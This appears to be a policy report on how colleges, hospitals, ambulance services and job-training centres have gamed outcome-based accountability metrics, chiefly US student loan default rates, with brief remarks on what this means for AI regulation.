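# How regulated actors evade outcome-based accountability metrics, and what this implies for AI deployment rules

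## Outcome rules and the parts of a metric

An outcome-based rule attaches consequences to measured results and lets an organisation choose its own methods. US colleges have been subject to such rules for decades. A college whose former students default on their federal loans too often can lose access to federal student aid, the government grants and loans on which most colleges depend. Regulators of artificial intelligence have begun to collect similar results, including crashes of self-driving vehicles and the rates at which hiring software selects men and women. Organisations in both fields can respond by improving the outcome or by evasion, which here means any action, lawful or not, that improves the measured result without a matching improvement in the outcome the rule exists to protect.

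### Results, procedures and inputs

A rule for meat plants could require inputs, such as a cold store and a certain number of trained staff, or procedures, such as an hourly temperature check. It could instead set a ceiling on the share of meat samples that carry salmonella and let the plant decide how to meet it. The physician Avedis Donabedian divided the quality of medical care along the same lines in 1966, into structure, process and outcome. Following Donabedian, *Whatever can go wrong, need not go wrong*, a paper on quality in epidemiology, defines structure as the conditions of care (buildings, equipment, staff), process as the activity of caring, and outcome as the change in people that can be attributed to that care.

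*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator intervenes. Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or steps, performance-based rules prescribe results, and management-based rules require the firm to write its own plan. The US Department of Agriculture's 1996 rules for meat and poultry are management-based. Each plant must find the points in its process where it can control contamination, set a limit for each point and keep records, but the department does not dictate the limits. The rules mainly govern procedures, although a plant that ships contaminated meat also breaks them.

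The case for outcome rules depends on firms knowing more than regulators about their own operations. Coglianese and Lazer assume that a firm can generally work out how to reach a result more cheaply than the government can. A regulator who prescribes methods has to understand every plant, will ask too much of some and too little of others, and removes the incentive to find a cheaper method. If the regulator prescribes the result instead, it doesn't need most of that knowledge and doesn't have to watch the firm at work.

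But the regulator must be able to see the result, which enthusiasts for outcome rules tend to overlook. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, an outcome rule is practical when the government can measure outputs, or good proxies for them, at low cost. Where it cannot, and where firms also differ too much for one prescribed technology, they favour mandatory planning. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* gives the example of emissions limits that would require continuous monitoring of hundreds of thousands of smokestacks and pipes. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, argues that the reasons for preferring outcome rules remain largely theoretical, and that such rules can work badly when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. Organisations that want to evade an outcome rule exploit these weaknesses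 in definition, measurement and monitoring.

### The parts of a metric

Most of the metrics in such rules have the same general form:

metric = counted events ÷ counted population

The rule counts only events within a certain period, compares the result with a pass mark, and relies on records that somebody holds.

A hypothetical city licenses firms that repair lifts. It wants repairs to last but cannot watch every mechanic, so it lets a firm keep its licence only if no more than 5% of the lifts it repairs in a month break down again within 30 days. In March, one firm repairs 200 lifts, and 12 of them break down again within 30 days. The metric is 12/200, or 6%, so the firm loses its licence.

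The counted event is a second breakdown, and somebody had to decide whether that includes, say, a door that sticks for a minute. The measurement window is 30 days, so a failure on day 31 does not count. The cohort, the group whose results the city counts together, is the lifts that the firm repaired in March. The denominator, the total by which the city divides the number of bad events, is 200. Here the denominator is the size of the cohort, but it can be something else. For a fleet of cars, the cohort would be the fleet and the denominator might be the miles it drove. The threshold is 5%, so the firm faces no penalty for 10 failures but must close if it has 11. The records are the firm's own logbook. Complaints from building managers might have given the city a different figure for the same lifts.

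### Five responses

The firm has five ways to lower its figure. It can make a real improvement by fitting better parts, so that fewer lifts fail. It can postpone events by using a patch that holds for six weeks and then fails. It can select which lifts enter the count by turning away the twenty oldest in the district. It can relabel events by writing "adjustment" in the log instead of "breakdown". Or it can report falsely by leaving the return visit out of the log.

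Of these, only false reporting is normally unlawful. In the United States, for example, it is a crime to knowingly make a false statement to a federal agency on a material point. Postponing and selecting are normally lawful unless the rule forbids them or the selection breaks another law, as it would if the firm turned customers away because of their race. Relabelling is false reporting if the rule defines "breakdown" and the firm departs from that definition, but if the rule leaves the word undefined, the firm may choose the reading that suits it.

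Volkswagen's diesel emissions case, which *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* in Issues in Science and Technology uses as a warning from another industry, is near that border. The company's engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed the car's performance during it. The readings were accurate on the test bench but misrepresented the car on the road, and the US Environmental Protection Agency treated the matter as cheating. Much gaming is milder and requires no lawbreaking. Shehata's *When university metrics backfire* draws on 52 interviews across 18 UK business schools and describes academics who fitted their research topics to what they thought journals wanted, and institutions that worked on their teaching indicators.

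### The test of evasion

The city cannot tell from the firm's logbook alone which of the five responses the firm chose. It can check for evasion by comparing the metric with a second measure of the same outcome. If the metric improves and the second measure does not, evasion is the likely explanation. Suppose the city also asks the managers of all 200 buildings that wanted a repair in March whether the lift failed again within 90 days, regardless of who repaired it. Before the firm reacted to the rule, the lifts in 20 of those buildings had failed again.

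| The firm's response | Logbook: failures within 30 days | City survey: failures within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 200 (6.0%) | 20 of 200 |
| Real improvement | 8 of 200 (4.0%) | 14 of 200 |
| Postponing three failures past day 30 | 9 of 200 (4.5%) | 20 of 200 |
| Turning away 20 old lifts, which had 5 of the 12 failures | 7 of 180 (3.9%) | 20 of 200 |
| Relabelling three breakdowns | 9 of 200 (4.5%) | 20 of 200 |
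| Omitting three breakdowns | 9 of 200 (4.5%) | 20 of 200 |

The survey detects postponement because its window is longer, and it detects selection because it includes the lifts that the firm refused (assuming that they fared no better elsewhere). A 30-day survey of the firm's own customers would have missed both. A second measure is only useful if it differs from the first in the part that the firm has manipulated. Even then, a gap between the two measures doesn't prove evasion. If the district's lifts were ageing, a firm could improve its work and the 90-day figure might still be 20. The case for evasion is much stronger when someone can also show how the firm did it.

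Real regulators have faced a worse version of this problem, without the survey. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) lists four situations that the government and the public cannot tell apart when a hospital's reported figures meet the target. All may be well. The hospital may have met the target at the expense of work that nobody measures. It may have met the target in a way that defeats the target's purpose. Or it may have missed the target and hidden this with ambiguous or invented data. As an example of harm to unmeasured work, eye clinics in Bristol met a waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. By one estimate, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. A target for family doctors to see patients within two working days led many practices to refuse any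 booking further ahead than that.

England's ambulance services show several of these responses at once. From 2002 the government gave each service a public rating of zero to three stars, and the chief executive of a zero-star service risked dismissal. The main target was to reach 75% of "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within 8 minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that 3 of 32 services met the target in 2000–01 and 26 of 31 in 2004–05. Wales had the same target but no ratings, and its service stayed below 60%.

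Part of the English gain was false. In about a third of the services, staff had "corrected" response times by hand. Inspectors detected this from the distribution of times. In an accurate record, the number of responses falls unevenly as the minutes pass, but in some of these records it jumped at 8 minutes and dropped immediately afterwards. Where they saw a break, the inspectors fitted a trend to the calls that crews had reached between 7:01 and 8:00 and compared the number it predicted for the next minute with the number logged. They estimated that the most dramatic corrections had raised a service's performance by at most 6%, against total gains of up to 20% since 1999. Services had even more freedom in labelling calls. Each decided for itself what belonged in category A, and the share of emergency calls given that label varied fivefold between services. Staff at many services alleged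 that colleagues chose or changed the category to suit the response time, but the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once.

An LSE summary of Bevan's research nonetheless lists ambulance response times among the measures that gaming cannot easily distort. This seems to conflict with the finding that records were altered in a third of services. The two are consistent if "easily" is a matter of degree, because the tampering was common but small compared with the real change. That change was in speed, which Donabedian would class as process, while the outcome is whether patients live. Bevan and Hamblin therefore suggest also measuring the rate at which patients' circulation returns after a cardiac arrest. If response times improved and that rate did not, somebody should ask how the services achieved the faster times.

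### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two maxims from the 1970s describe the general problem. The first is Goodhart's law, which the Reserve Bank of Australia traces to a July 1975 conference paper by Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England (reprinted in Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*). As Goodhart (2006) restates it, a pattern that has held in past statistics tends to break down once somebody relies on it "for control purposes". He was writing about the link between the quantity of money and the rest of the economy, which broke down when central banks tried to use it to set policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

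The American psychologist Donald Campbell stated what is now called Campbell's law in a 1976 paper on assessing planned social change. It holds that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure people will face to corrupt the indicator, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, a school experiment in Texarkana paid contractors according to gains in pupils' test scores, and the contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test.

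Campbell called his evidence predominantly anecdotal, and neither law predicts how far or how fast a given metric will decay. The ambulance figures were distorted under pressure but still showed a large real gain. How distorted a metric becomes depends on its parts, so the chapters on colleges and on AI examine each part separately.

### The rules on AI and on colleges

This report examines three groups of AI rules. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. New York City requires bias audits of some automated hiring tools. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the providers of general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. Some of these rules are not fully outcome-based, because they collect results without attaching penalties or mostly prescribe procedures. The AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents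 involving high-risk systems, and *Issues in Science and Technology* raises the question of what institutions should do once those being monitored can predict such monitoring. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, expects firms to split up or rebrand systems to stay clear of regulatory thresholds. Paz argues from how complex systems behave and gives no cases, so examples of evasion have to come from the colleges.

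Federal student aid consists of grants and loans under Title IV of the Higher Education Act. More than 17 million people apply each year on a federal form, the FAFSA, according to New America's *The Facts on FAFSA and Financial Aid Offers* (2025); the government paid out nearly $130 billion in fiscal year 2024. The money generally goes first to the college, which takes its tuition and fees and passes on the rest to the student. Students don't have to repay grants, but they owe loans to the government and usually start repaying them some months after they leave. By then the college has already collected its fees, and it normally loses nothing directly if a borrower never repays. The cohort default rate, which tracks how many of a college's borrowers default within a set period, gives the college a stake in whether they repay. The 2025 earnings test gives it a stake in what graduates earn by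 comparing their pay with that of workers who lack the credential.

Federal Student Aid (2026), the Education Department office that runs the loan programmes, counted 42.6 million people with $1.7 trillion in loans at the end of March 2026. About nine million of them were in default, on $220 billion. By November, according to *Trump admin plans to hire student loan debt collectors* (Blake, 2026), the defaulted debt stood at about $234 billion and the Treasury was preparing to take over its collection. A further 8.4 million people had a loan in forbearance, which counts as current even though the borrower can postpone payments while interest accrues.

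Since July 2025 the office has also published a nonpayment rate for each college, which is close to the lift survey. The rate is the share of borrowers entering repayment between January 2020 and May 2025 who were more than 90 days behind. In May 2026 it was 25% or higher at about 2,000 institutions. Federal Student Aid suggests that this rate may be more reliable than the official default rate until pandemic-era relief no longer affects the default rate.

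A college needs the Education Department's approval to take part in these programmes, and it can lose its place. Imagine a college with 1,000 students, 700 of whom pay with federal aid. If the aid stops, many of the 700 cannot pay, and the rest will be tempted to move to a college where they can still use their aid. Meanwhile, the buildings and most of the salaries cost the same as before. Such a college must keep its default rate within the limit to stay open, so if it is slightly over, it has good reason to spend heavily on lowering the rate by the quickest means available.

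## Timing windows and loan defaults that fall after the count ends

A college can lower its cohort default rate by delaying defaults, without helping anyone repay. The rate covers roughly the first three years of repayment, so a default in the fourth year never counts against the college.

### How the rate works

Federal Student Aid's *Official Cohort Default Rates for Schools* defines a cohort as a college's borrowers who enter repayment in one federal fiscal year, which runs from 1 October to 30 September. The window for counting their defaults closes at the end of the second fiscal year after that.

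cohort default rate = members of the cohort who default before the window closes ÷ all members of the cohort

Borrowers usually enter repayment six months after they graduate, drop out or fall below half-time study. Someone who left college in June 2012 would have entered repayment in December 2012 and joined the 2013 cohort, whose window closed on 30 September 2015. A borrower with several loans from the same college counts once. Nationally, 11.3% of the 2013 cohort defaulted before the window closed, according to an Education Department briefing, *National Student Loan Cohort Default Rate*. A college risks losing access to federal aid if its rate reaches 30% three years in a row or exceeds 40% in any one year.

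This figure is usually called the three-year rate, but it covers three full years only for borrowers who enter repayment on 1 October. The period is shorter for those who enter later, falling to two years for those who enter on the following 30 September.

A federal loan goes into default after 270 days of missed payments, as Kerr explains in *Five Things to Know About the Cohort Default Rate* (2026), written for the think tank Third Way. For the cohort default rate, however, the department doesn't count a default until the borrower is 360 days past due. The 360-day figure comes from *Federal Student Loans* (2018), the main study of how colleges manage the rate, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

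Timing made the default rate look better long before GAO looked into forbearance. The national rate, which then covered two years, fell from 22.4% for the 1990 cohort to 4.5% for the 2003 cohort. Department officials gave GAO several reasons, including better training for colleges and the closure of many colleges with the worst rates. They also cited a 1998 law that lengthened the time a loan could go unpaid before it counted as in default, so fewer defaults fell inside the window. Until 2006, students could also consolidate their loans while still enrolled. This made the window start early, and because students don't have to make payments while enrolled, most of the window had passed before any payment was due.

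Borrowers in forbearance cannot default while it lasts, but they stay in the denominator because the department treats them as "in repayment". The same is true of borrowers in deferment, who can postpone payments because they meet set conditions, such as being back in college or out of work.

### A default in month 41

Suppose a borrower enters repayment on 1 October, never makes a payment, and agrees to forbearance after missing eleven monthly payments, which resets the loan to zero days past due.

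| Month of repayment | What happens | Days past due at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1–11 | The borrower misses every payment | about 335 |
| 12–29 | Forbearance | 0 |
| 30–36 | The borrower misses every payment again; the window closes | about 210 |
| 37–41 | The borrower goes on missing payments and defaults | 360 |

Forbearance delays the borrower's default from month 12 to month 41 at the earliest, five months after the count ends. The borrower is no better able to pay and owes eighteen months' more interest. The default does not appear in a later year's rate either, because the department never moves such a borrower into another cohort.

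A longer window makes it harder to delay defaults until after the count ends. Congress lengthened the window from two years to three in a 2008 law, starting with the 2009 cohort. Under the two-year rate, a borrower who entered repayment in October and had already missed eleven months of payments needed only two months of forbearance. Default would then take another twelve missed months, pushing it to month 25, after the window closed. Under the three-year rate, the same borrower needs fourteen months of forbearance. That is not much of an obstacle, because the contractors that collect the loans, called servicers, can grant up to twelve months at a time and renew it for up to 36 months in a row. Two months is still enough for a borrower with the same missed payments who enters repayment on 30 September, because the count ends two years later.

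Congress lengthened the window to three years before GAO's 2018 findings, although Kerr describes the change as a response to them. Every cohort GAO studied already had the three-year window, so the findings show what colleges could still do after the extension.

### What the consultants did

Some colleges hire default management consultants to contact former students who have fallen behind on their loans. Forty-eight of these firms had registered with the department by December 2016. GAO examined nine, choosing firms that had many clients, specialised in this work or used unusual methods. The nine served more than 1,300 colleges with over 1.5 million borrowers in the 2013 cohort. They are not a representative sample, and GAO included some practices that the firms had already dropped, so the findings show what consultants have done but not how common it was.

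Five of the nine firms, which served about 800 colleges, encouraged forbearance over options that might have suited the borrower better. The main alternative was an income-driven plan, which sets payments as a share of income, sometimes at $0, and forgives any balance left after 20 or 25 years. Four firms sent borrowers unsolicited letters or emails that enclosed only a forbearance application, and asked them to return it to the firm instead of the servicer. One of these firms falsely wrote that people who defaulted could lose food stamps and Supplemental Security Income. Its telephone script covered only postponement. Staff were to tell borrowers to "stick to their guns" before connecting them to the servicer, and to tell the servicer that the borrower wanted forbearance.

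Until 2013, another firm gave gift cards to borrowers who took forbearance. The department had found the same practice at a chain of colleges that has since closed. One former student there said she was up to date with her payments when she was offered $25 to apply for forbearance.

The firms' contracts help explain this. Eight of the nine firms had no client that paid them to contact overdue borrowers outside the window. Four earned fees based on how many overdue borrowers they brought up to date within the window, and two of those four tied their employees' pay to the same number. One firm charged again each time a borrower fell behind and caught up, so it earned more from a borrower who relapsed than from one who recovered for good.

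Speed matters under such a contract, and a servicer can grant the most common kind of forbearance over the telephone, with no documents. One consultant promised in a letter to do it in five minutes. An income-driven plan generally requires a written application, which the servicer has up to 15 business days to process. The president of one client college told GAO that he did not care whether the consultant used forbearance, as long as borrowers did not default within the window and the firm followed federal regulations. Nearly 90% of that college's borrowers in the 2013 cohort had spent time in forbearance.

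Department officials replied that servicers protect borrowers from bad advice, because they must explain every repayment option before they grant forbearance. Servicers also earned $2.85 a month for each borrower in repayment, compared with $1.05 for each borrower in forbearance. This defence is reasonable in principle, but some consultants stayed on the line while the borrower talked to the servicer, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had reported in 2015 that servicers sometimes steered people into forbearance themselves. The department also said that the law gave it no explicit power over what colleges and consultants tell former students. Most of these practices, though evasion in the sense used here, therefore did not clearly break any rule of the loan programme.

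### Forbearance in the national figures

GAO analysed federal loan records for the 2009 to 2013 cohorts at 4,138 colleges to see whether the pattern went beyond a few firms. It left out colleges with fewer than 30 borrowers in a cohort. The share of borrowers who spent at least 18 months of the window in forbearance rose every year, from 10% of the 2009 cohort to 20% of the 2013 cohort. The share with any forbearance rose from 39% to 68%.

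| Time in forbearance, 2013 cohort | Share of borrowers | Defaulted inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 20.3% |
| Less than 18 months | 48% | 8.7% |
| 18 months or more | 20% | 1.7% |

The last column overstates the effect of forbearance. A borrower who defaults in month 12 cannot accumulate 18 months of forbearance, so early defaulters are bound to be scarce in the bottom row. Better evidence comes from the year after the window closed, when 9.4% of the long-forbearance group defaulted, more than five times the share that had defaulted during the entire window. GAO concluded that long forbearance may have delayed these defaults without preventing them.

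If 20% of the cohort were in long forbearance and 9.4% of those defaulted in the following year, then about 1.9% of all borrowers defaulted late. By this rough calculation, counting them would have raised the national default rate from 11.3% to about 13%. Some of them would have defaulted late even without forbearance, and other borrowers in long forbearance must have defaulted even later. The distortion was modest nationally, but it could be much larger at a single college, because the share of borrowers who had long forbearance and did not default inside the window ranged from zero to 65% across colleges.

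GAO also looked at the 364 colleges whose official default rates fell by ten percentage points or more between the 2009 and 2013 cohorts. But between those cohorts, the share of their borrowers in long forbearance doubled, and the share paying down their loans halved. Of the 2013 borrowers in long forbearance at these colleges, 1.4% defaulted inside the measurement window and 11.3% defaulted in the year after it.

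The repayment rate is the share of borrowers who, after three years, are not in default and have repaid at least $1 of the original loan. Like the building managers' survey in the lift example, it is a second measure that postponement cannot improve, because a borrower who pays nothing during forbearance does not reduce the principal. Across all colleges, the repayment rate fell from 66% for the 2009 cohort to 46% for the 2013 cohort.

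But the repayment rate can count borrowers who pay every bill on time as failures, because payments on an income-driven plan can be too small to cover the interest. Enrolment in these plans rose from 3% to 22% of borrowers over the same five cohorts, so part of the fall in the repayment rate probably reflects a change that was good for borrowers. This weakens the comparison for the 364 colleges too, though it can't explain why long forbearance doubled there.

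GAO calculated what three years of forbearance would cost a borrower who owes $30,000 at 5.7% interest on the standard ten-year plan. Forbearance adds $5,130 in unpaid interest to the balance, which raises the monthly payment from about $329 to about $385. A borrower who could not afford the original payment is unlikely to be able to afford the higher one. Over the life of the loan, the borrower pays $6,742 more, an increase of 17%.

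### Other explanations

Forbearance is a legitimate form of help. Officials and loan experts told GAO that it suits people with a problem, such as a medical bill, that will last a few months to a year. A borrower who takes it on a consultant's advice, finds work and resumes payment benefits, and so does the government. It is hard to tell how much of the increase in forbearance came from colleges trying to protect their default rates.

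Department officials suggested that the recession of 2007–09 had led more people to postpone payments, but this fits the dates poorly. The 2013 cohort, whose window ran from October 2012 to September 2015, used far more forbearance than the 2009 cohort, which entered repayment during or just after the recession. The recession may still have contributed indirectly, if people who went to college because they could not find work had more trouble repaying their loans.

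They also pointed to administrative forbearance, which servicers apply for their own convenience, such as while processing an application for an income-driven plan or when the department moves loans from one servicer to another. About 30% of the borrowers in the 2013 cohort who used forbearance had only this kind. That explains some of the rise from 39% to 68%, but not the doubling of forbearance lasting 18 months or more, because officials said that administrative periods should last no more than 60 days. The 18-month figure is therefore better evidence than the overall rise.

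Ease of access is harder to rule out as a cause of the national increase in forbearance. Borrowers who can get relief in a five-minute call may choose it over a form that asks about their income, even if nobody has pushed them. The national records cover colleges with and without consultants, and do not show who suggested the forbearance. GAO wrote that nobody can determine how many long-forbearance borrowers would otherwise have defaulted inside the window, and that its figures did not account for whether colleges' behaviour had contributed. The scripts and contracts prove that some firms used forbearance to manage the rate, and the loan records show that forbearance improves colleges' rates. How much of the national increase the firms caused is unknown.

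### Taking borrowers out of the count

GAO tested one possible correction by recalculating each college's default rate for the 2013 cohort without the borrowers who had spent 18 months or more in forbearance and had not defaulted inside the window. Officially, 35 colleges had a rate of 30% or higher. The new calculation added 265 more, 21 of them above 40%. In 2016–17, 261 of the added colleges received a combined $2.7 billion in federal loans and grants.

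The calculation removes borrowers from the denominator but leaves the number of defaults unchanged, so the rate had to rise at any college with at least one removed borrower and at least one default. It rose at 4,057 of the 4,138 colleges. The calculation therefore does not show that 265 colleges had escaped detection.

Imagine a college with 1,000 borrowers in its cohort. If nobody postponed payments, 320 would default inside the window, a rate of 32%. The college steers 80 of those 320 into long forbearance, and they default after the window closes. In the last two rows of the table, another 220 borrowers also spend 18 months in forbearance but never default.

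| Method | Defaults counted | Borrowers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No postponement | 320 | 1,000 | 32.0% |
| Official rate after postponement | 240 | 1,000 | 24.0% |
| Exclude the 80 postponed defaulters, the only users of long forbearance | 240 | 920 | 26.1% |
| Exclude all 300 users of long forbearance | 240 | 700 | 34.3% |
| Count the 300 in a later cohort instead | 320 | 1,000 | 32.0% |

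Excluding people amounts to assuming that they would have defaulted at the same rate as those who remain. If the excluded group consists entirely of postponed defaulters, that assumption greatly understates their default rate, and the corrected rate of 26.1% is still well below the true rate of 32%. If the group has 300 members, 80 of whom default, its default rate is 26.7%, lower than the 34.3% among the rest, so the corrected rate is too high. The correction would be exactly right only if the college had 250 users of long forbearance, since 240 ÷ 750 is 32%.

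Exclusion would still leave colleges with a reason to postpone defaults. By moving 80 defaulters out of the count, the college in the example still lowers its rate from 32% to 26.1%, safely below 30%. Long forbearance for people who were going to repay anyway would raise its rate, because each of them shrinks the denominator. A college that understood the formula would therefore try to reserve forbearance for the borrowers most likely to default. GAO's hope that exclusion would push colleges towards income-driven plans has some basis. If the same 80 people went onto such plans and did not default, they would stay in the denominator and the rate would be 24%, but the college would have to do more work to gain those two extra points.

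Counting borrowers later avoids the guesswork. In the table's last row, the college moves its 300 forbearance users into a later cohort and receives 300 similar borrowers from earlier ones. If intake is the same every year, each cohort has 700 new borrowers with 240 defaults and 300 delayed ones with 80, so the default rate settles at 32%. GAO suggested a version of this to Congress in July 1999. Its proposal would have removed borrowers in deferment or forbearance at the end of the window and put them in a future cohort once they resumed payment. The Education Department's inspector general recommended a similar change in December 2003.

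As worded, the 1999 proposal would still miss the borrower in the calendar above, who left forbearance after month 29 and was seven months behind when the window closed in month 36. Because the borrower was not in forbearance at the end of the window, the rule would keep them in the original cohort as a non-defaulter. It would be safer to count only the months in which a payment was due toward the window. The borrower had eleven such months before the forbearance and twelve after it, and so would default in the 23rd month of 36. However, if a borrower had three years of forbearance, the college's final result could arrive three years later.

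Congress has adopted none of these proposals. GAO still listed its 2018 proposals as open in February 2026. Bills introduced in 2021, 2022 and 2024 would have changed how the default rate treats long forbearance, but none became law, and nobody had introduced another in the current Congress.

### When the organisation picks the date

Colleges cannot choose when the department measures them, so they have to delay defaults until after the count ends. Local agencies in a federal job-training programme of the 1980s, by contrast, could choose when they were measured. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe several rounds in which agencies evaded the programme's metrics and the metrics were then revised.

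More than 620 training centres served poor and unemployed adults under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982. A centre could win a modest budget increase if enough of its trainees had jobs on the day it closed their files. Under an earlier programme, centres had kept the files of unsuccessful trainees open, some for two or three years after the last contact. The Department of Labor therefore required centres to close a file after 90 days without training.

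When a trainee had a job on the last day of training, the centre typically closed the file immediately, before the trainee could lose the job. When a trainee had no job, the centre used the 90 days, closing the file as soon as the trainee found one or, failing that, on the last day allowed. If centres had been required to report on the day training ended, their employment rates would have been 20 percent lower on average.

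By the end of the financial year, most centres had unemployed trainees whose files they could close either before or after the year ended. Centres well above or far below their target tended to close these files immediately and start the new year without them. Centres close to their target tended to wait. Helping trainees look for work could explain some of the waiting, but a trainee's need for help does not depend on how close the centre is to its annual target, so this pattern is hard to explain except as management of the metric.

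The centres that timed their reports most aggressively also produced the smallest gains in trainees' earnings. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) concludes that the practice harmed the programme's real purpose, and attributes this to staff spending time watching the files instead of training people. But badly run centres might have both timed their reports and trained people poorly, in which case the timing would not have caused the poor results.

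In 1990 the department began to measure employment and earnings over the three months after a file closed, which gave centres less control. Courty and Marschke later invited 16 centres to take part in a survey, and 13 did. Of the 11 managers who answered the relevant questions, nine said their staff had begun to monitor trainees until the follow-up date. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothing during those months, and case managers pressed employers to keep people on. All the managers said they offered no placement help or counselling after the third month. Three months of steady work is a better result than a job on one chosen day, so the change probably did some good, but the researchers suspect it may just have shifted the centres' attention to a date three months later.

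They see a trade-off that no design removes between a short window, which gives a quick answer that is easy to manipulate, and a long one, which gives a truer answer that may come too late to use. The programme's experimental evaluation covered only 16 centres, took seven years and cost over $21 million by one estimate. Defaults are easy to postpone past the cohort default rate's window, and the rate is also slow to appear. The official figure for the 2023 cohort came out in September 2026, about three years after the last of its members had entered repayment.

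### The pandemic pause and the return of defaults

The federal government paused payments on federal loans from March 2020 until September 2023, which kept defaults out of the count for every college, as the consultants had done for their clients. During a year-long "on-ramp" after that, it regularly reset overdue accounts. The national default rate fell from 7.3% for the 2018 cohort to 2.3% for 2019 and zero for 2020 and 2021. Ferguson reported for the National Association of Student Financial Aid Administrators that it was zero again for 2022. The pause was meant to help borrowers, so it was not evasion, but it still stopped the metric from working.

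According to The College Investor's *Cohort Default Rate Hits 0.4% For FY 2023* (2026), 14,296 of the 2023 cohort's 3,372,244 borrowers, or 0.4%, had defaulted when the window closed on 30 September 2025. A borrower who missed a payment due on 15 October 2024, and every payment after it, would have been 360 days past due on 10 October 2025, ten days after the window closed. Federal Student Aid describes October to December 2025 as the first quarter in which many accounts could reach that point. Members of the 2023 cohort who defaulted in that quarter will never count against their colleges.

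Estimates of what followed differ, partly because the sources define default differently. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, uses credit reports and counts borrowers as in default at 270 days past due. It estimates that about 1 million borrowers defaulted in the last quarter of 2025 and 2.6 million in the first quarter of 2026. Federal Student Aid, which uses 360 days, reported that the number of borrowers in default rose by about 1.3 million in the latter quarter. *Student Loan Defaults Nearly Doubled In A Year* (Farrington, 2026) reports that by early December 2026 a record 9.8 million people were in default, owing $250.4 billion, about 15% of the federal portfolio. That total includes people who left college long ago, so it does not show what the 2023 cohort's rate would have been without the pause. But with so many borrowers in default, the 0.4% rate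 cannot be taken as a sign of health, and the Education Department itself warned that the rate may give "an overly favorable picture".

The department's nonpayment rate has been the more useful warning. *Default Rates Offer Warning for Colleges* (Blake, 2026) reported that the number of institutions with a rate of 25% or higher rose from just over 1,800 in February 2026 to nearly 2,100 by October. Many of the borrowers who are not paying attended for-profit colleges (Turner, 2026, *The 500 colleges where former students aren't repaying their loans, and why*).

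The nonpayment rate has no cut-off three years after a borrower starts repaying, so it would still count a default in month 41. But a borrower in forbearance is not behind on payments, so a college could lower this rate too by arranging forbearance shortly before the department takes its snapshot. Colleges have little reason to do so while no penalty depends on the rate. If Congress attached a penalty, the nonpayment rate would need a safeguard against this use of forbearance, which the default rate lacks.

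Draft default rates for the 2024 cohort are due in early 2027. The post-pandemic repayment on-ramp covered up to the first year of that cohort's window, so The College Investor slightly overstates the change when it calls these the first rates without any pandemic protection. Many borrowers on SAVE, a now-defunct income-driven plan, also spent much of the window in forbearance. The new rates will probably be far higher than 0.4% but still understate how many borrowers would have defaulted without these protections.

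Kerr argues that Congress should modernise the default rate as it returns, and wants a shorter timeline for assessing repayment. Faster publication would be welcome, but a shorter window would bring back the position before 2009, when two months of forbearance could be enough to delay a default past the end of the count. A repayment rate might work better alongside the default rate than it did in GAO's study, because the Repayment Assistance Plan, new in 2026, waives unpaid interest and adds matching payments that reduce the balance. Congress would still have to decide whether to count principal paid by the government as the borrower's progress.

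Colleges now have good reason to hire the consultants again. Federal Student Aid's *Request for Institutions to Update and Maintain Default Management and Prevention Plans* (2026) urges colleges with high nonpayment rates to act before their default rates rise, and suggests they consider outside firms experienced in finding and contacting borrowers. In its other 2018 proposal, also still open that month, GAO asked Congress to require colleges and their consultants to give borrowers accurate and complete information about their options.

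## Cohort definitions and which graduates are counted

A college that cannot delay a borrower's default may still be able to change which other borrowers are counted in the same rate. Each federal identification number has its own cohort default rate and can cover one campus or many. The company that owns the campuses decides, within limits, how many numbers to use.

### Merging campuses

Each campus reports its graduation rate under its own code. Carnegie Classifications' *How to Identify an Institution for the Purposes of Measuring Socioeconomic Mobility* (2024) counts 6,681 of these codes. The federal loan database uses a different code that often covers several branches, which then share one combined default rate.

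In December 2012 eight US senators asked the Education Department to investigate colleges that exploited this. Lautenberg, Harkin and colleagues (2012) cited a Senate report in which an executive of a for-profit company acknowledged that merging 29 of its numbers into three would change its default rates. Another company had sought to merge 19 numbers into one, and four of the 19 were at risk of losing federal aid. NCLC's *Stopping Default Rate Manipulation* (2012) reports that, in a memo that year, the Institute for College Access and Success, a research and advocacy group, described other ways to manipulate the rate and called on the department to crack down.

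The rules allowed colleges to merge numbers, and a company might do so to cut paperwork. The executive's remark proves that the company knew how the merger would affect its rates, but not that it merged for that reason. The case of the 19 numbers is more suspicious, because four of them were already in trouble.

Imagine a company with two campuses, North and South, and the following results for one year's cohort.

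| | Borrowers | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 140 | 35% |
| South | 1,600 | 320 | 20% |
| Merged college | 2,000 | 460 | 23% |

North's rate was also above 30% in the two previous years, so on its own it would now risk losing federal aid. If the company merges the campuses, their combined rate is 23%, although the same 460 people are in default.

The merger also erases North's record. According to *Change in Status and Evasion*, an archived Department of Education guide for colleges, a merged college inherits the past rates of whichever college had more borrowers entering repayment in the two latest cohorts, which here is South. A much smaller South, with just over 200 borrowers and a 20% default rate, would still bring the pooled rate below 30%. The merged college would then inherit North's two bad years, because North would be the bigger campus, but it would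 not have a third in a row.

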